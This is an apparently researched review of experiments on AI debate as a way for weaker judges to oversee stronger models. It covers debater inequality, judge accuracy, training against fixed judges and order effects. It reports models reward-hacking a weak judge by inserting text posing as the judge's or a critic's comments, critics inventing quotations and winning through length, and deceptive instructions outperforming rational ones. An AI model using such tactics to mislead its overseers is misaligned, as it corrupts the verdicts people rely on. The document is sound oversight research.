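Experiments on AI debate vary several kinds of inequality, and results about one are easy to mistake for results about another. Galanter asked about a strong party facing a weak one, which in AI debate means unequal debaters. Most researchers have instead used two copies of the same model and a weaker judge, because the purpose of debate is to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Others have asked whether a particular answer, role or speaking turn gives a debater an advantage, even when the debaters are identical.

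### A stronger debater against a weaker one

A direct test would give the honest debater the weaker model, fewer attempts at each speech or less time to reason, and count how often the judge still chose the right answer. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. Researchers usually hold debates between unequal models only to rank them, then measure the judge's accuracy in debates between copies of the same model.

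In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small language model to debate questions about short stories. The judge saw only the passages the debaters quoted. One trained version beat the model from before this training 79 percent of the time. When a model debated its own copy, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often after training than before. Improving both debaters therefore helped the judge, but this result doesn't show how accurate the judge would be if a trained dishonest debater faced an untrained honest one.

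In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) used the same two measures but improved the debaters' written instructions instead of training the model. Instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts, though the test used only 10 questions. In one run, instructions based on rational argument did best early on, but instructions based on deception overtook them in the last two of 20 rounds of selection.

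Some of the clearest evidence that a more capable model wins more debates comes from questions with no right answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) matched four models against each other on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70 percent of the time against GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It did not win by getting the easier sides, because each model argued both, or by having the truth on its side, because the questions had no right answer. When a question does have a right answer, the evidence may limit what a more persuasive debater can achieve, but these debates don't measure that limit.

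Unequal debaters may also cause trouble in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both as a generator that solves a mathematics problem and as a critic that argues the solution is wrong. In preliminary experiments, a critic that did not learn gave no better results than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator. They also matched each role against slightly older and newer versions of the other. Early on, a little extra training raised a debater's win rate, but neither role clearly improved after about 40 percent of the training.

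The evidence is better for the extreme case, in which nobody argues for the right answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Some sessions were debates between two copies of GPT-4o. The others were consultancies, the usual baseline in debate research, in which one copy argued for a single answer that was wrong about half the time. The table combines the paper's separate results for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first opinion.

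| Who argued | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Two debaters | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| Consultant for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The judges were right 33 percentage points less often when only the wrong answer had an advocate than when both answers had one. With a weak honest debater, their accuracy would presumably be between those two levels, unless the debater argued so badly that it discredited the right answer. Under the contest formula, a side that makes no effort always loses, but here the right answer won 37 percent of the time without an advocate. That fits Osório and Luppi's objection that effort cannot overcome everything. The judges had their own opinions and could question the consultant, so the right answer might win less often on a subject they knew nothing about.

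### Two equal debaters and a weaker judge

Two papers from 2024 set the pattern for tests of weaker judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al.) used stories that the judge could not read, and debate helped the judge more than consultancy did. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the story, so part of it came from the debaters' quotations rather than their criticism of each other. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al.) added mathematics, coding and logic problems in which nothing was hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the gains over consultancy were smaller in that study.

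In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how fast supervision fails as the gap in ability between the supervisor and the system it supervises grows. They used each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, as a measure of its general ability. A 400-point gap in Elo ratings means that the stronger side should win about 91 percent of the time. They estimated that debate would succeed in supervising a system 400 points above the first judge 51.7 percent of the time, and less often for stronger systems.

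The 51.7 percent figure is the success rate for a whole chain, not the accuracy of a single debate. In the chain, a trusted model judges a somewhat stronger one, which then judges a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. If the chain had two equally reliable steps, each would succeed about 72 percent of the time. If it had only one, 51.7 percent would be hardly better than tossing a coin.

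On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Engels and colleagues expected the second result because the debaters work against each other. They found similar patterns on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, greater ability made little difference for either judges or debaters. They paired debating models with judges, not with each other, so the debaters' results do not mean that a strong debater has no advantage over a weak one.

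Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The score below is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed.

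| Debaters and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in score from consultancy to debate | Judge checked, in consultancy and in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74%, 65% | +7 to +14 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 63%, 13% | +14 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 61%, 29% | +16 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68%, 59% | No clear change | 82%, 31% |
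| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65%, 52% | No clear change | 67%, 53% |

The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain which judges benefited. The last pair had a gap of 13 points and gained nothing, while the first had a gap of 9 points and gained at least 7. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. We cannot tell which condition matters more, because there were only five pairings and two of them failed both.

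Where debate helped, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic, so the judge was largely adopting the critic's answers after checking them. Neither model in these experiments had to defend an answer it would otherwise have rejected, so a judge that does well here might still be misled by a deceptive critic.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a worse result for debate on expert-level questions. Judges were right 49.2 percent of the time after a standard debate and 62.1 percent after a discussion in which the two models looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their minds. But Jiang and colleagues assume both models cooperate in good faith, and accept that a dishonest model could defeat either method.

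### Training against a weak judge

A fixed judge faces a harder test when the debaters are being trained, because they can learn its weaknesses. In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a debater of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned from the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The problems resembled those in a difficult American school mathematics competition, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of them on its own.

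Without a critic, the generator's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while its rewards kept rising. It had learned to produce solutions that the judge rewarded instead of solving the problem. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions included comments written as if by the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

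The two-point gain is small. The more useful result is that accuracy did not collapse, because a developer who does not know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

Self-play alone did not make the two roles equal, however. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer ones. Kenton and colleagues kept critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which stopped the critic from winning through length but left it less room to explain a subtle error.

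They then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to invent quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the generator reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with one critique and the normal judge. The generator's replies used words in capitals and accusations, so the improvement did not come from politeness.

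Extra rounds helped less in the experiments without training. Elasky and colleagues found that, where debate helped, a single critique and a full debate led to the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. A reply to a critic seems to matter most when the judge cannot check the critic's claims itself.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and AI judges, again without training the debaters. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. The results for individual judges were mixed:

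| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = .068). The title's contrast between people and AI models is also partly due to their different starting points. The people had far more room to improve, since about half the judges were meant to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. Even after the debate, they were less accurate than either of these AI judges. People's accuracy was higher still, at 65.3 percent, when a panel voted with some votes counting more than others. But in discussions among judges of the same kind, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one.

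### Positions that are easier to win

The order of speaking can decide a debate between equals. In 2025, Carro and colleagues ran some debates in which the second debater could read the first one's speech before replying, and so always had the last word. The second debater won significantly more than half the time in every matchup except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. If both debaters write their speeches at the same time, neither gets this advantage.

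One side may also have the more persuasive answer. Carro and colleagues asked each model for its own view several times, in different words, and kept only the questions on which every model was consistent. All four models won more often when they argued for the view they had stated. This gives some support to the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the advantage helps the right answer win only if the honest debater believes that answer and its opponent does not believe the wrong one.

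The result may also come partly from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the debaters tended to share its opinions, they would win more often when arguing for their beliefs even if they argued no better. Looking only at questions on which the two debaters disagreed would help to separate these explanations. GPT-5-chat rated the debaters' arguments against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant, which makes it less likely that debaters write better when they believe what they are arguing.

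### What swapping sides corrects

Researchers often hold each debate twice, with the models swapping answers the second time, so that neither looks stronger because it got the easier side. If the judge chooses the same answer both times, each model has one win. Researchers can also swap the order in which the judge reads two speeches, provided the debaters wrote them at the same time. If the second speech replies to the first, researchers have to hold a new debate in which the other model opens.

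Swapping sides makes the comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate or protect a weaker honest debater. The average result can also hide how often the stronger model wins with the wrong answer. The table compares two imaginary judges under the contest formula.

| | Judge who often recognises the truth | Judge who responds only to skill |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer wins between identical debaters | 80% | 50% |
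| Stronger model wins when it is right | 94% | 72% |
| Stronger model wins when it is wrong | 50% | 72% |
| Stronger model's average after swapping | 72% | 72% |

A weaker honest debater would win half its debates before the first judge and 28 percent before the second, a difference that is hidden if researchers report only the last row. A tournament that swaps sides on questions with known answers already provides the data to tell these judges apart. Researchers only need to report the stronger model's wins separately for debates where it argues for the right answer and debates where it argues for the wrong one.

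### Measuring decisiveness for an AI judge

None of these studies uses the contest formula, so applying it to AI debate is an inference. Two measurements would be enough for a first estimate of m, the judge's decisiveness. Debates between identical models with equal budgets would give θ, the honest side's chance of winning when effort is equal. Repeating those debates with four times as many attempts at each speech for the dishonest debater, and nothing else changed, would show how far the honest side's win rate falls.

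| Honest side's win rate with equal budgets | Its win rate when the dishonest side has four times the budget | Implied m |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 80% | 67% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 20% | 2 |

With 400 independent debates in each condition and a true m of 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 0.23 in each direction. Testing more budget ratios would show whether a single m fits them all. The researcher should also test giving the extra attempts to the honest side, because the formula assumes they help both sides equally. If they help the honest side more, giving both debaters larger budgets should make the verdicts more accurate.

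Existing win rates cannot replace this experiment. For example, o3 won 70 percent of the time, which is odds of about 2.3 to 1. That would correspond to 2.3 times as much effective effort if m is 1, or 5.4 times if m is 0.5. Nobody measured o3's effort, so m cannot be calculated from its win rate. An experiment that varies the budget has a milder form of the same problem. If the fourth attempt at a speech is rarely better than the first three, the estimate of m will be low even if the judge is very responsive to good arguments. A 2026 study by Gould and colleagues, as Kenton and colleagues summarise it, found that a critic improved accuracy but that choosing the best of several critiques added little. The extra critiques may rarely have been better, or the judge may not have responded much to better ones.

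An erratic judge also causes errors. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury was unanimous in only 38.3 percent of 60 debates between different models. As in Katz's model, such randomness weakens the effect of both effort and the merits on the outcome. A low m is therefore good news only if the honest side wins most of the equal debates. Averaging several verdicts from the same judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, reduces the randomness but not a consistent preference for longer speeches.

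### Which courtroom advantages could recur?

Of the advantages litigants have in court, a larger budget is the most likely to recur in AI debate, for instance if two companies' models debated each other or if only one debater could search the web. Having a model debate a copy of itself under equal limits removes this advantage, but one answer can still be easier to defend than the other, as the factoring example shows.

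Reputation should matter much less in AI debate than in litigation. The debaters cannot settle, and a model that keeps no memory of earlier debates has nothing to gain from frightening its next opponent. The nearest equivalent to reputation is a judge that trusts one model more than another. Elasky and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both cite evidence that language models tend to favour their own writing when judging. Two copies of the same model would benefit equally from this bias, but a debater related to the judge might have an advantage over an unrelated one.

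A debater cannot strike judges from a list, as a brokerage firm can strike arbitrators, but in training it meets the same judge thousands of times and learns what that judge rewards. A judge that never changes learns nothing about the debater. In self-play both sides learn what the judge rewards, so neither gains the advantage over its opponent that Egan and colleagues found in arbitration. The judge can still become less accurate, much as arbitrators' competition for work lowered awards in Egan and colleagues' model even when investors knew every arbitrator. Replacing the judge from time to time, or using a panel of different models, might help, though Carro and colleagues found that none of their panel methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges.

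Stamina matters little when the rules fix the number of turns and the length of each speech. A debater cannot run out of money halfway through, as a litigant can, or be worn down by waiting, but it can run out of words. The instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* treated any argument that a debater did not answer as conceded. Under that rule, if each debater had 150 words, one could make six brief false claims that each take 50 words to refute, and the other could answer only three. Self-play would give both debaters the same chance to do this, but false claims are often quicker to make than to refute, so the rule would favour the dishonest side. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, an honest debater can win by refuting a single claim, which avoids the problem.
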